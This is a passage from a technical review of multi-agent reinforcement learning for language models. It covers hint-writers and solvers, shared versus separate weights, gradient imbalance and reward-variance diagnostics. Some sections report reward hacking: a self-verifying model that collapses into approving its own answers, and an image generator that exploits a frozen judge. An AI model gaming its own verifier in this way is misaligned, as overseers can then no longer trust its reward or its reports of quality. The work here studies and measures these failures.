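Once both roles can learn, the gap also appears in the previous section's invented example, where followed hints lead to success 90% of the time if good and 30% if poor. As before, f is the probability that the solver follows a hint. Let a be the share of good hints and p the solver's success rate alone. The expected reward is

$$J(a,f)=f\,(0.3+0.6a)+(1-f)\,p.$$

Each role's incentive is the slope of J in the variable it controls:

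$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=0.6f,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial f}=0.3+0.6a-p.$$

The hint-writer's incentive is again proportional to f. The solver gains from following only if

$$a>\frac{p-0.3}{0.6}.$$

This threshold is 0.5 for a solver that succeeds 60% of the time alone and 0.83 for one that succeeds 80% of the time alone.

Suppose each update moves a and f by half their slopes and keeps both between 0 and 1. Each cell below gives the share of good hints, then the probability of following them.

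| Update | p = 0.6, mostly poor hints | p = 0.6, mostly good hints | p = 0.8, mostly good hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.26, 0.11 | 0.66, 0.23 | 0.66, 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0 | 0.81, 0.35 | 0.72, 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0 | 0.92, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.30, 0 | 1, 0.57 | 0.74, 0 |

With p at 0.6 and mostly poor hints, the hints improve for three updates, but the solver stops following them before they reach the threshold. The hint-writer's incentive is then zero, so the share of good hints stays at 30%. When the hints start above the threshold, the two roles reinforce each other, and after three further updates the solver follows every hint and succeeds 90% of the time. The last column starts with the same hints and solver behaviour as the middle one, but the difference in the solver's unaided success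 rate is enough to cause collapse instead of success.

The average reward rises in all three cases, from 0.564 to 0.6 in the first and from 0.772 to 0.8 in the last, because a solver that stops using unreliable hints gets more answers right. Someone watching only the reward would think training was working as intended.

A pair that starts below the threshold can still recover. If p is 0.6 and both a and f start at 0.4, one update raises a to 0.52, past the threshold, while f falls only to 0.37. For small steps, such a pair recovers if a + f is above the threshold and collapses if it is below.

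In a real model, probabilities come from weights through a softmax and never reach exactly zero. If a and f each depend on one weight through the logistic function, and training uses exact gradients, the hints always cross the threshold eventually, but this can take a very long time. With p at 0.8, a at 0.1 and f at 0.5, the solver's probability of following falls to about 0.0003 before the hints are good enough. By then the hint-writer's incentive is more than a thousand times weaker than at the start, and sampling noise would swamp it. An entropy bonus for the hint-writer can keep the hints from ever crossing the threshold, because it pulls a towards one half, well short of 0.83. Eccles and colleagues make the same point about rewards for varied messages, which push a speaker back towards randomness.

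*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* describes an earlier model of this kind, in which the listener learns how often to listen. Listening is penalized, so the listener listens less often until the speaker's signals become useful.

The illustration assumes that the solver follows or ignores hints without judging them. A solver that could recognise poor hints would follow only the good ones and succeed with probability 0.9a + (1 − a)p. For p below 0.9, this beats working alone whenever any hints are good, so the threshold disappears. Collapse therefore depends on the solver being unable to check the quality of hints easily.

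### The reader also sees the problem

A solver that could not see the problem would have a p near zero. The threshold is negative for any p below 0.3, so such a solver would gain by following even the worst hints in the illustration. Seeing the problem raises p and lets the solver attempt an answer without relying on the hints.

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) make a similar distinction in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of neural networks that learn to communicate. In a referential game, the sender knows which of two pictures is the target and the receiver must pick it out, so success depends on the message. In richer environments, communication is secondary, and they advise first checking whether the agents use it at all.

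Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They trained pairs of small networks on games where each player picks an action and a payoff table for each player determines the rewards. Both players saw both tables and could exchange messages before acting. The messages looked meaningful because they correlated with the sender's next action. But changing a message had almost no effect on the other player's action in 89% of games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of games with eight.

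To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict a player's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message made little difference, so the payoff tables already contained most of the information it could have given the reader. This supports the idea that a well-informed reader has little use for messages. However, the players' interests only partly coincided, and the experiment had no comparison group without access to the tables.

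For language models, the best evidence comes from Qu and colleagues, who measured their solver with and without abstractions. AMC, a contest that feeds into AIME, is much easier for these models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Solver | AIME, alone | AIME, with abstractions | AMC, alone | AMC, with abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.75 | 36.25 | 86.41 | 78.01 |
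| Trained without abstractions | 37.92 | 34.90 | 86.41 | 81.99 |
| Trained with abstractions | 38.04 | 42.45 | 87.25 | 88.35 |

Before reinforcement learning, abstractions raised scores slightly on AIME, the hard contest, and lowered them by more than eight points on AMC, the easy one. The threshold predicts this pattern, since a solver that already succeeds 86% of the time has many correct answers that a misleading abstraction could turn wrong. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of two or three points there is weak evidence, but the AMC gap is larger.

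These figures show an incentive to ignore abstractions, but not a solver ignoring them. A solver whose accuracy changes by eight points when it receives a note is clearly responding to it. No one has published measurements of a solver learning to ignore its notes during training, the outcome Qu and colleagues feared.

### Early messages are poor

Networks with random initial weights start at the worst possible point, because the messages are meaningless and the reader cannot yet interpret them. Eccles and colleagues report that their agents often failed to use the channel, but that those that began to use it meaningfully went on to find at least a locally optimal way of communicating. These two outcomes resemble those in the table of updates.

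A listener can learn to ignore a speaker even when it needs the speaker's message to do well. In one game, the speaker and listener each see a different handwritten digit, and the listener must give the sum. Without a message, the listener could be right only about one time in ten. Even so, the agents learned the task more easily when extra training terms encouraged them to use the communication channel.

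Language models start from a better position, but their hints often don't help without further training. Qu and colleagues tried several abstraction-writers before any reinforcement learning, and most combinations of writer and solver brought no gain. Only long, detailed abstractions from o4-mini, a strong OpenAI model, helped consistently on two sets of school-level maths problems, and only when the solver was capable enough. The researchers therefore first trained their writer to imitate o4-mini's abstractions, using only examples that had raised a solver's success rate. In the illustration, this corresponds to raising a before letting f change.

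Their choice makes sense if the threshold matters, but it does not prove that the threshold matters. The missing experiment is to train the same pair from good and poor starting hints and track how much the solver's answers depend on the hints.

### The reader improves faster

As a solver gets better at working without hints, the hints must be better to remain useful. If 70% of hints are good, a solver that follows them succeeds 72% of the time. This helps a solver that succeeds 60% of the time alone, but once its solo success rate reaches 80%, it does better ignoring the hints, even though they are as good as before.

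Qu and colleagues' results contain a possible example. Training without abstractions raised the solver's unaided AIME score by about four points, but abstractions that had helped the original solver lowered the trained solver's score by three points. In their joint system, however, the unaided score rose by a similar amount and the score with abstractions rose by more. A solver can therefore get better at using help as it gets better on its own. The illustration leaves this out because it fixes the success rates of followed hints.

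The solver can also learn faster in another sense, by changing f more quickly than the hint-writer changes a. If it learns k times as fast in the illustration, a pair starting below the threshold recovers only if

$$f>\sqrt{k}\,\Big(\frac{p-0.3}{0.6}-a\Big).$$

If the solver adjusts four times as fast, it must start out following hints twice as often for the pair to recover. A solver that adjusts instantly would immediately ignore every hint below the threshold, leaving the hint-writer with no incentive.

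Calvano and colleagues' receiver also adjusts instantly, and their sender still learns to communicate, so a fast reader is not enough to cause collapse. A fast reader does harm when slightly informative messages are worth less to it than no messages, because it then starts ignoring the writer before the writer can improve. There is no evidence from language models here either. A direct test would vary the two roles' learning rates in one system and keep everything else the same.

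### Both roles must change together

In the illustration, once the solver has stopped following hints, improving the hints alone does not raise the reward, and following the existing hints lowers it. If the hint-writer started giving good hints and the solver started always following them at the same time, the reward would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Ordinary training never makes that joint change, because it changes each role in the direction that increases reward given the other's current behavior.

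When agents must invent a code, two probabilities have to rise together for communication to escape a local optimum, according to *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024). The speaker must become more likely to send a signal, and the listener must become more likely to respond correctly to it. Eccles and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem and identify it as one reason independent agents struggle to learn to communicate.

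Pretrained language models have already solved much of the coordination problem because they share a language before training starts, so they interpret phrases such as "factor the left-hand side" in much the same way. Qu and colleagues gave their solver no special preparation for reading abstractions, since the base model could already use them. o4-mini's success rate rose from 80.38% to 85.83% when it was given abstractions from their small writer, even though the two had not trained together. The roles still have to coordinate on quality, since the solver gains by responding to hints only if enough of them are good.

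## What changes when the roles share one set of weights?

The derivation of the vanishing signal assumed that the hint-writer had its own weights. With separate weights, an ignored hint-writer changes only through noise and any KL penalty or entropy bonus. If it shares its weights with the solver, each update to the solver can also change the hints, even when the hints don't affect the reward.

### Two terms in one gradient

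If the same weights θ produce both the hint m and the answer y, the gradient of the expected reward on a problem has a term for each role:

$$\nabla_\theta V(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x,m)-V(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid x)\big]}_{\text{hint-writing}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-Q(x,m))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)\big]}_{\text{solving}}.$$

When the solver ignores hints, Q(x, m) equals V(x) for every hint and the hint-writing term is zero. The solving term generally remains as long as some answers succeed and others fail. Call it g_solve. A small step of size η along it changes the log-probability of a hint by about

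$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid x)\cdot g_{\text{solve}}.$$

This product can have either sign. Practice at solving might improve the hints by improving the model's mathematics, or it might turn them into full solutions. While the solver uses the hints, a change that makes them worse lowers the reward, so the hint-writing term counteracts it. Once the solver ignores the hints, their quality no longer affects the reward, and nothing in the reward counteracts the change.

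In the earlier invented example, the hint-writer had one weight, which set the share a of good hints through the logistic function. The gradient for that weight is 0.6f·a(1 − a), where f is the probability that the solver follows a hint. Suppose that half the hints are good at first and that the solver's updates push the same weight down with a constant force of 0.03. If the solver follows every hint, the share of good hints still rises until the two forces balance at about 95%. If f is below 0.2, the hint-writer's own gradient is always smaller than 0.03, and good hints gradually disappear.

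In principle, roles that share weights can do anything that roles with separate weights can. In *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026) prove a similar result for control problems that pass through known phases, such as daily traffic cycles. One policy that observes the current phase can reproduce any set of separate policies, provided there is no restriction on the functions it can represent. A role prompt identifies the role just as their phase label identifies the phase, so differences between shared and separate weights must come from finite networks, limited data and the course of training. Sharing also has an advantage, because a shared policy learns from the data of all phases, while each separate policy learns only from its own phase.

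### How averaging the loss divides the gradient

The way training code averages the loss also affects how much each role contributes. Zeng and colleagues average over the tokens of each output and then over outputs. Leaving clipping aside, their shared gradient is

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{roles } k}\ \sum_{i\in k}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),$$

where N is the number of outputs from all roles, Lᵢ is the length of output i, and y_{i,t} is its t-th token, whose probability depends on everything before it. Every output has the same total weight, so each token in a short output counts for more.

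In the voting workflow, three voters each solve the problem, and an aggregator reads their answers and writes the final one. In the maths run where the roles shared one model of 1.7 billion weights (1.7B), voters averaged 2,241 tokens and the aggregator 163, so each aggregator token counted almost 14 times as much as a voter token.

A rough calculation shows why this favours the aggregator. If all token gradients had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the length of their average over L tokens would shrink in proportion to 1/√L. The aggregator writes only a quarter of the outputs, but its gradient would then make up about 68% of the sum of the two roles' gradient lengths. Averaging over all tokens at once would give it about 13%.

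The measured share was higher still, at 76% to 90%. The rewards cannot explain the difference, because all four outputs from one run of this workflow have the same advantage. The table gives the ranges that Zeng and colleagues found at different points in training. Each role listed decides the final answer, except the evaluator, which decides whether to accept it. The last column refers to the voters, workers or generator that write solutions.

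| Shared run | Role | Share of gradient | Share of outputs | Its mean length | Solution length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 0.6B, maths | Aggregator | 54–78% | 25% | 465 | 2,675 |
| Voting, 1.7B, maths | Aggregator | 76–90% | 25% | 163 | 2,241 |
| Voting, 4B, maths | Aggregator | 91–96% | 25% | 289 | 1,795 |
| Revision, 1.7B, maths | Evaluator | 79–95% | 50% | 1,080 | 3,331 |
| Orchestration, 4B, maths | Synthesiser | 30–76% | 20% | 1,021 | 3,200 |
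| Voting, 1.7B, code | Aggregator | 15–33% | 25% | 832 | 875 |
| Revision, 0.6B, code | Evaluator | 52–62% | 50% | 873 | 1,300 |

On code, where the lengths are closer, the shares stay near an even split.

Sharing weights does not cause the imbalance. When the 1.7B voting workflow had separate adapters, the aggregator's gradient still made up 78% to 89% of the total on maths, but it changed only the aggregator's adapter. In the shared run, a gradient of similar relative size also changes the weights the voters use.

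### Shared and separate adapters compared

These measurements come from 36 training runs by Zeng and colleagues. They combined three workflows, two tasks and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and trained each combination once with a shared adapter and once with separate ones. The workflows were voting, revision (an evaluator and a generator) and orchestration (an orchestrator, workers and a synthesiser). The table gives the percentage of validation problems solved before training and at each run's best checkpoint within 300 steps.

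| Workflow and size | Maths, untrained | Maths, separate | Maths, shared | Code, untrained | Code, separate | Code, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, 0.6B | 11.3 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 6.5 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| Voting, 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Orchestration, 0.6B | 13.0 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Revision, 1.7B | 28.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 12.0 | 22.7 | 16.2 |
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
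| Orchestration, 1.7B | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 15.0 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| Revision, 4B | 48.2 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 25.5 | 30.3 | 38.1 |
| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 29.7 |
| Orchestration, 4B | 54.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 | 31.3 |

Training improved every workflow. Zeng and colleagues treat peaks less than about two points apart as ties, because accuracy can vary that much from one checkpoint to the next. By that standard, separate adapters peaked higher than the shared adapter in seven of the nine maths pairs and tied in the other two. On code, at an equal number of training steps, separate adapters were clearly ahead only for revision with the two smaller models. The shared adapter had a large lead for revision with the 4B model on code, but the separate run ended early, and at equal steps the lead is a statistically insignificant 1.8 points.

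Training the roles together was often no better than training one model alone. When the researchers put a model trained alone into every role, it matched or beat the trained voting and orchestration workflows. Only the revision workflow with separate adapters beat it, at every size on maths and at the two smaller sizes on code. In that workflow, the evaluator learned to send back answers that had hit the length limit, and the generator learned to complete them on its next turn.

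#### Slow learning under a shared adapter

In the shared runs on maths, the roles that write solutions generally learned slowly. Reward-signal collapse is an unlikely explanation for the voters. The trained 1.7B aggregator's answer matched the majority in 235 of the 263 cases where the voters split two to one, so it clearly depended on their answers. Small updates were not the problem either, because the shared adapter moved farther per training step than the fastest separate adapter. But the voters contributed only 1% to 9% of the combined gradient, measured along that gradient's direction.

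To test whether this imbalance slowed the voters, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's loss by its role's average length, which gave the long solutions more weight. The shared policy then made 90% of its gain by step 136 instead of step 281. Early in training, separately trained voters led the ordinary shared ones by 7.3 points, and reweighting closed 56% of that gap. At the runs' peaks, the gap was 4.9 points, and reweighting closed 43%. The division of the gradient therefore explains a substantial part of the slow learning in this workflow, but about half the gap remains.

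A role can dominate the shared gradient even when the wording of its messages makes no measurable difference. In the shared 1.7B revision run on maths, the evaluator supplied at least 79% of the gradient. At the best checkpoint, the researchers replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that asked for another attempt whenever an answer hit the length limit. Accuracy was 50.6% with the rule and 50.5% with the evaluator. The evaluator had learned to reject nearly all answers that hit the limit, so its verdicts mattered, but its written critiques added nothing measurable. With the smallest model, removing the evaluator lowered accuracy, probably because its critiques often stated the answer.

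#### Later decline under separate adapters

On maths, the voting and orchestration workflows with separate adapters peaked and then got worse at the two larger model sizes. The 1.7B voting workflow fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, by which time the version with shared weights had overtaken it. The lost accuracy came from the voters, whose outputs became increasingly random.

The three voters share one adapter. The training code updated it once for each voter's batch, so it took three steps for every step the aggregator took. Combining the three updates into one step delayed the decline. That run was still improving after step 400 and peaked at 60.9%.

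This decline does not require an unresponsive aggregator to block the reward signal, since it also occurred when each voter's reward depended only on its own answer and when the researchers removed the aggregator. It does not require separate weights either. The reweighted shared policy learned almost as fast as the separate adapters and then lost 14.5 points, more than the adapters lost.

### One model for hints and solutions

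Qu and colleagues trained their abstraction-writer and solver as two models, but they also tried using one model for both roles. They first gave it light supervised training on problems paired with abstractions and solutions. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model "very quickly" lost the ability to propose abstractions. They reported no measurements from this attempt and did not isolate the cause. At least three explanations are possible, each with a different test.

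| Explanation | What would have happened | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Success stopped depending on the abstraction, so nothing in the reward protected the skill from other updates | Early in training, give the solver different abstractions for the same problem and see whether its success rate changes |
| Gradient dominance | Better abstractions still earned more reward, but the solver's updates outweighed that signal | Give the abstraction-writer's loss more weight and see whether the skill lasts longer |
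| Forgetting | Practice at writing solutions overwrote a skill that the light supervised training had barely established | Train the model only to solve problems and see whether it loses the skill just as fast |

A missing signal could explain why the abstractions stopped improving, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model quickly lost the skill. Something else must have changed the weights, such as the solver's updates or noise. The missing signal and forgetting could therefore have acted together.

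Whether the solver's gradient dominated depends on how the training code averaged the loss. The two-model system averaged the solver's loss over all tokens, and solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long. If the single model used the same method for both roles, the long solutions would probably have contributed more to the gradient than the short abstractions. Short outputs dominated in the maths runs of Zeng and colleagues, who averaged the loss over each output separately.

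Qu and colleagues suggest training the model more extensively before reinforcement learning, or intervening during it. Either could help under more than one of these explanations. The success of their two-model system does not settle which explanation is right, because its abstraction-writer had separate weights and also learned offline, from batches of abstractions that the researchers had already scored.

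### When the reader is also the judge

A downstream role can also become insensitive by approving everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that writes an answer and then judges it against a checklist of requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. The answer is the message, and the verifier is the downstream role. The reward depends on how many requirements the verifier judges the answer to have met, and no outside program corrects its judgement during training.

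The researchers started from Cohere's Command R7B model and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check exactly. With no safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse". Once the verifier marks nearly every requirement as met, good and bad answers get the same reward and the generator has nothing to learn from.

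They give two reasons why shared weights make this likely. The generator and verifier have the same blind spots, so the verifier is most likely to be overconfident about the very answers the model tends to write. The model can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. If r_θ(x, y) is the verifier's score, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

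The first term on the right-hand side of the equation makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second term raises the score of whatever the model already writes. A solver that ignores hints must still answer correctly to earn a reward, but this verifier earns more by approving wrong answers.

A flat reward explains why the generator would stop improving, but not why it fell by 19 points. Before the verifier began approving every answer, it may have rewarded bad answers more than good ones, or its own updates may have damaged the generator. Dash and colleagues did not measure these effects separately.

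#### Keeping the verifier strict

Their remedy combines several measures:

- The model judges each requirement several times, which reduces noise in the reward.
- It also trains as a verifier, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. For the recent answers, the labels come from repeated votes, and the code discards cases where the votes are too divided.
- A penalty discourages yes votes on answers that failed to pass the whole checklist.

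With labelled examples, three votes per requirement and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model scored 74.77%. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raised the score to 75.56%, probably because a strong penalty also suppresses deserved approval. Adding the model's recent answers raised it to 76.27%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.02%.

The full remedy therefore improved on the starting model by about three points. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, and the collapse developed over 400, so they do not show that the remedy prevents collapse in longer training. The remedy also requires labelled examples from outside the loop.

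#### A judge that changes as a side effect

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) tested more directly whether training one role alters another. They studied image generators that can also judge how well an image matches its prompt. Their training code blocked the gradient that would have made the judge more lenient, so only the image-generating role received updates. The judge used the changing weights in one version and a frozen copy in the other.

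The experiment used a fixed set of good and bad image pairs, built before training, to test how well the judge ranked them. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The judge's score fell from 0.812 to 0.630 under shared weights but stayed at 0.812 with the frozen copy. Updates meant for the generator had damaged the judge, even though the judge had no gradient of its own. This supports the argument about hint-writers, although the experiment involved no hints.

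### What separate weights leave in place

Separate weights prevent this kind of side effect, because training the solver doesn't change the hint-writer's weights, and a large gradient in one role can't dominate the other's update. Partial separation may help too. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 simulated agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, first with one shared network and then with ten networks, one for each of ten groups. The agents consistently cooperated better with ten networks. But they all had the same role and sent no messages, so this is only weak evidence about upstream and downstream roles.

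A verifier whose weights are fixed can still judge poorly. Dash and colleagues used the original model as a separate, fixed verifier, and after 200 steps the generator scored 73.83%, about the same as at the start. Under the same conditions, a larger separate verifier brought it to 82.41%.

Chen and Pan froze the judge, which protected it from damage, but the generator learned to exploit its mistakes. The score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt requests, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and by 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the loss occurred even without shared weights. The frozen judge also became less reliable as the images changed. The correlation between its scores and those of three outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

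They then let the judge change with the generator for 250 steps before freezing it. This removed 89% of the effect of sharing, but image quality still declined, with GenEval falling from 0.495 before training to 0.449. Outside judges had to supply the missing information. Having them score one image in sixteen raised GenEval to 0.544, and a fuller method that also chose which images to send them and scored partly noised versions reached 0.602. Unlike a verifier that approves everything, the model's own judge still gave different images different rewards, so the generator had a signal to learn from. Without the outside judges, however, training on that signal lowered image quality.

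If the hint-writer has its own weights, its gradient is the hint-writing term alone, which is zero when the solver ignores the hints and Q is flat. Separate weights also don't remove the solver's incentive to ignore unreliable hints. They can preserve the skill an ignored hint-writer already has, but they give it no way to learn which hints would help.

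## What does the spread of rewards show, and what does it miss?

GRPO training code already computes the mean and standard deviation of every group's rewards, so logging them requires no extra calculation. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when a run earns no reward. These figures show whether a group can produce an update, but not whether the differences in reward are related to the messages.

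### Standard deviation within a group

Razin and colleagues proved that an input with almost no spread in reward has almost no expected gradient, which is the main reason to watch the standard deviation. They estimated the spread from ten outputs per input. In their work on single agents, Wang and colleagues stop a run if the reward variance stays below a tenth of its initial level for five updates in a row.

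With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation depends only on how many attempts succeed. If k attempts out of G succeed, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)}.$$

Logging the spread of rewards therefore adds nothing to a log of each group's success rate. In the running example, the solver succeeds 90% of the time with good hints, 30% with poor ones and 60% without help. As it stops following hints, its overall success rate stays at 60%, so the alarm would never go off, even though the signal variance falls from 0.09 to zero.

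The alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. A solver that has mastered its training problems has little spread in its rewards.

### The share of groups with equal rewards

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, count the groups that produce no reward update at all. Their advantage collapse rate is the share of a batch's N groups whose standard deviation σⱼ is zero, apart from rounding error:

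$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\sigma_j<10^{-6}\big].$$

They trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 500 maths problems of medium difficulty, using groups of eight answers per problem. Under GRPO, the average share of groups whose answers were all wrong or all right ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. For a maths model with 1.5 billion weights it was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all right.

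The rate early in training also predicts the final result. Across 245 runs that varied model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rate ten points higher goes with accuracy about three points lower in the fitted line. However, a small model on hard problems will fail whole groups more often and also finish with lower accuracy, so some of the correlation would exist even if groups with equal rewards did no harm.

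For an upstream role, the rate depends on how often the downstream role succeeds, not on whether it uses the messages. In the earlier calculation, when a solver ignores every hint, the hint-writer's rate can be under 2% or about 66%, depending only on how often the solver succeeds. A rate near zero, which He et al. describe as "optimal learning conditions", can therefore occur even when the solver ignores every hint.

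A softer version of the measure also counts advantages that are close to zero. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, uses the share of advantages with an absolute value below 0.1. This share rose during training, mostly because of groups in which nearly every attempt succeeded. With right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight, the smallest non-zero GRPO advantage has an absolute value of 0.38, so the softer measure equals the advantage collapse rate. It can add information only when rewards are more finely graded.

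He and colleagues also propose adding invented rewards to any group whose real rewards are all equal. These "virtual samples" affect only the mean and standard deviation in the advantage formula. With one virtual sample added to a group of eight, every output gets an advantage of +0.35 if all eight were right and −0.35 if all were wrong. The method cut the collapse rate to between 11% and 18% and raised average accuracy by about four to six points. It cannot help a hint-writer whose hints the solver ignores. All eight hints get the same advantage, so the update does not favour any of them. The update is also zero on average, because hints that don't affect the outcome are equally likely to appear in successful and unsuccessful groups.

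### The same figures, logged by role

Figures pooled across roles can hide what happens to one of them. If a hint-writer produces four hints for a problem and the solver tries each hint several times, the problem yields one group of hints and four groups of answers, so a pooled average mostly describes the solver.

Separate logs for each role help only if the roles' groups contain different rewards. In the workflows of Zeng and colleagues, every role gets the same final reward from the same runs, so most roles would have identical logs. The hint-writer's log becomes informative when each hint has its own average score over several continuations.

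The table shows the expected pattern in the running example when the solver tries each hint four times. As before, f is the probability that the solver follows a hint.

| f | Standard deviation of single rewards | Standard deviation of hint averages | Solver's standard deviation with one hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.357 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.277 | 0.466 |
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.246 | 0.489 |
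| 0 | 0.490 | 0.245 | 0.490 |

The standard deviation of the hint averages is the square root of the signal variance plus a quarter of the continuation noise. The standard deviation of the solver's rewards for a single hint is the square root of the continuation noise. As the solver stops following hints, the spread of the hint averages falls, but it levels off at 0.245 because averaging four attempts per hint leaves that much noise. Someone reading the log could easily mistake 0.245 for a healthy signal. The spread within the solver's own groups rises over the same period, so by the usual measure the solver has more to learn from when it ignores the hints than when it follows them.

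### Estimating the variance between messages

The remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. Sample n messages for one input and run c continuations from each, with at least two of both. Write r_{ik} for the reward of continuation k from message i, r̄ᵢ for the average reward of message i, and r̄ for the average of all of them. The estimate of the signal variance is

$$\hat S=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(\bar r_i-\bar r)^2}_{\text{variance of message averages}}-\frac{1}{c}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{1}{n(c-1)}\sum_{i,k}(r_{ik}-\bar r_i)^2}_{\text{variance within a message}}.$$

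The second part removes the continuation noise that remains in the message averages, so the estimate is correct on average.

The earlier group of four hints had success rates of 3/4, 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The variance of these rates is 0.042. The average variance within a hint is 0.292, and a quarter of that is 0.073. Subtracting 0.073 from 0.042 gives an estimate of −0.031, so the hints differ by less than chance alone would typically produce. If the rates were 4/4, 4/4, 1/4 and 1/4, the estimate would be +0.156.

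An estimate of a variance can be negative even though the variance itself cannot. Negative estimates should stay in the average over problems, because replacing them with zeros would make an ignored hint-writer appear to have a signal.

One problem gives only a rough estimate. If the hints have no effect and the continuation noise is σ², the standard error for a single problem is

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{nc(c-1)}+\frac{2}{n(n-1)c^2}}.$$

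With four hints per problem, four attempts per hint and a solver that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error of the signal variance estimated from one problem is 0.055. Averaging over 500 problems reduces it to about 0.0024. That is precise enough to detect a solver that follows half of its hints, for which the signal variance is 0.0225, but not one that follows a tenth of them, for which it is 0.0009. Reducing the standard error to half of 0.0009 would take about 15,000 problems, or 240,000 solver runs.

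Training on a single problem needs more continuations per hint than diagnosis does, because the trainer has to find out which of that problem's hints is best and cannot do so by averaging over other problems. This is why the earlier figures were about two continuations per hint for a solver that follows every hint and 266 for one that follows a tenth of them.

Even a precise estimate near zero cannot distinguish ignored hints from equally good ones.

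### Measurements in chains of two to ten agents

Chen and colleagues applied this estimate only to the opening message in six workflows of language-model agents that solve maths problems. For each of 500 problems per workflow, they sampled four alternative opening messages and ran the rest of the workflow four times from each.

They first checked how the noise behaves. A message's advantage is its average reward minus the average of the other messages, so it contains noise from both. If σ² is again the continuation noise, the variance due to noise is

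$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c}=\frac{\sigma^2n^2}{B(n-1)},\qquad B=nc.$$

B is the number of continuations used for that one decision. The formula does not include the number of agents. The observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value in all six workflows, with two to eight alternatives per message.

A long chain can still be noisier in practice, because a fixed budget of runs must cover more decisions. Eight runs spread evenly over five decisions give each decision fewer than two alternatives, which is too few to compare. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the main comparison by giving the first decision the same budget in every workflow.

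They also measured the reliability of each group's ranking of messages by splitting the four continuations of each message into two halves, ranking the messages by each half, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. If S is the signal variance and N is the noise variance of a four-continuation average, the expected correlation is S/(S + 2N). The observed correlations were within 0.04 of the values this formula predicts.

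The next table gives the noise for a single continuation, which is four times the figure Chen and colleagues report for an average of four. The total variance and the number of continuations needed follow from the other columns.

| Workflow | Opening role | Signal variance | Continuation noise | Total variance | Continuations for noise to equal signal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
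| Two-agent chain | Reasoner | 0.077 | 0.092 | 0.169 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | Reasoner | 0.014 | 0.152 | 0.166 | 11 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, four turns | Reasoner | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.095 | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| Planner with two parallel solvers | Planner | 0.025 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 5.3 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | Planner | 0.011 | 0.164 | 0.175 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | Reader | 0.003 | 0.196 | 0.199 | 65 | 0.01 |

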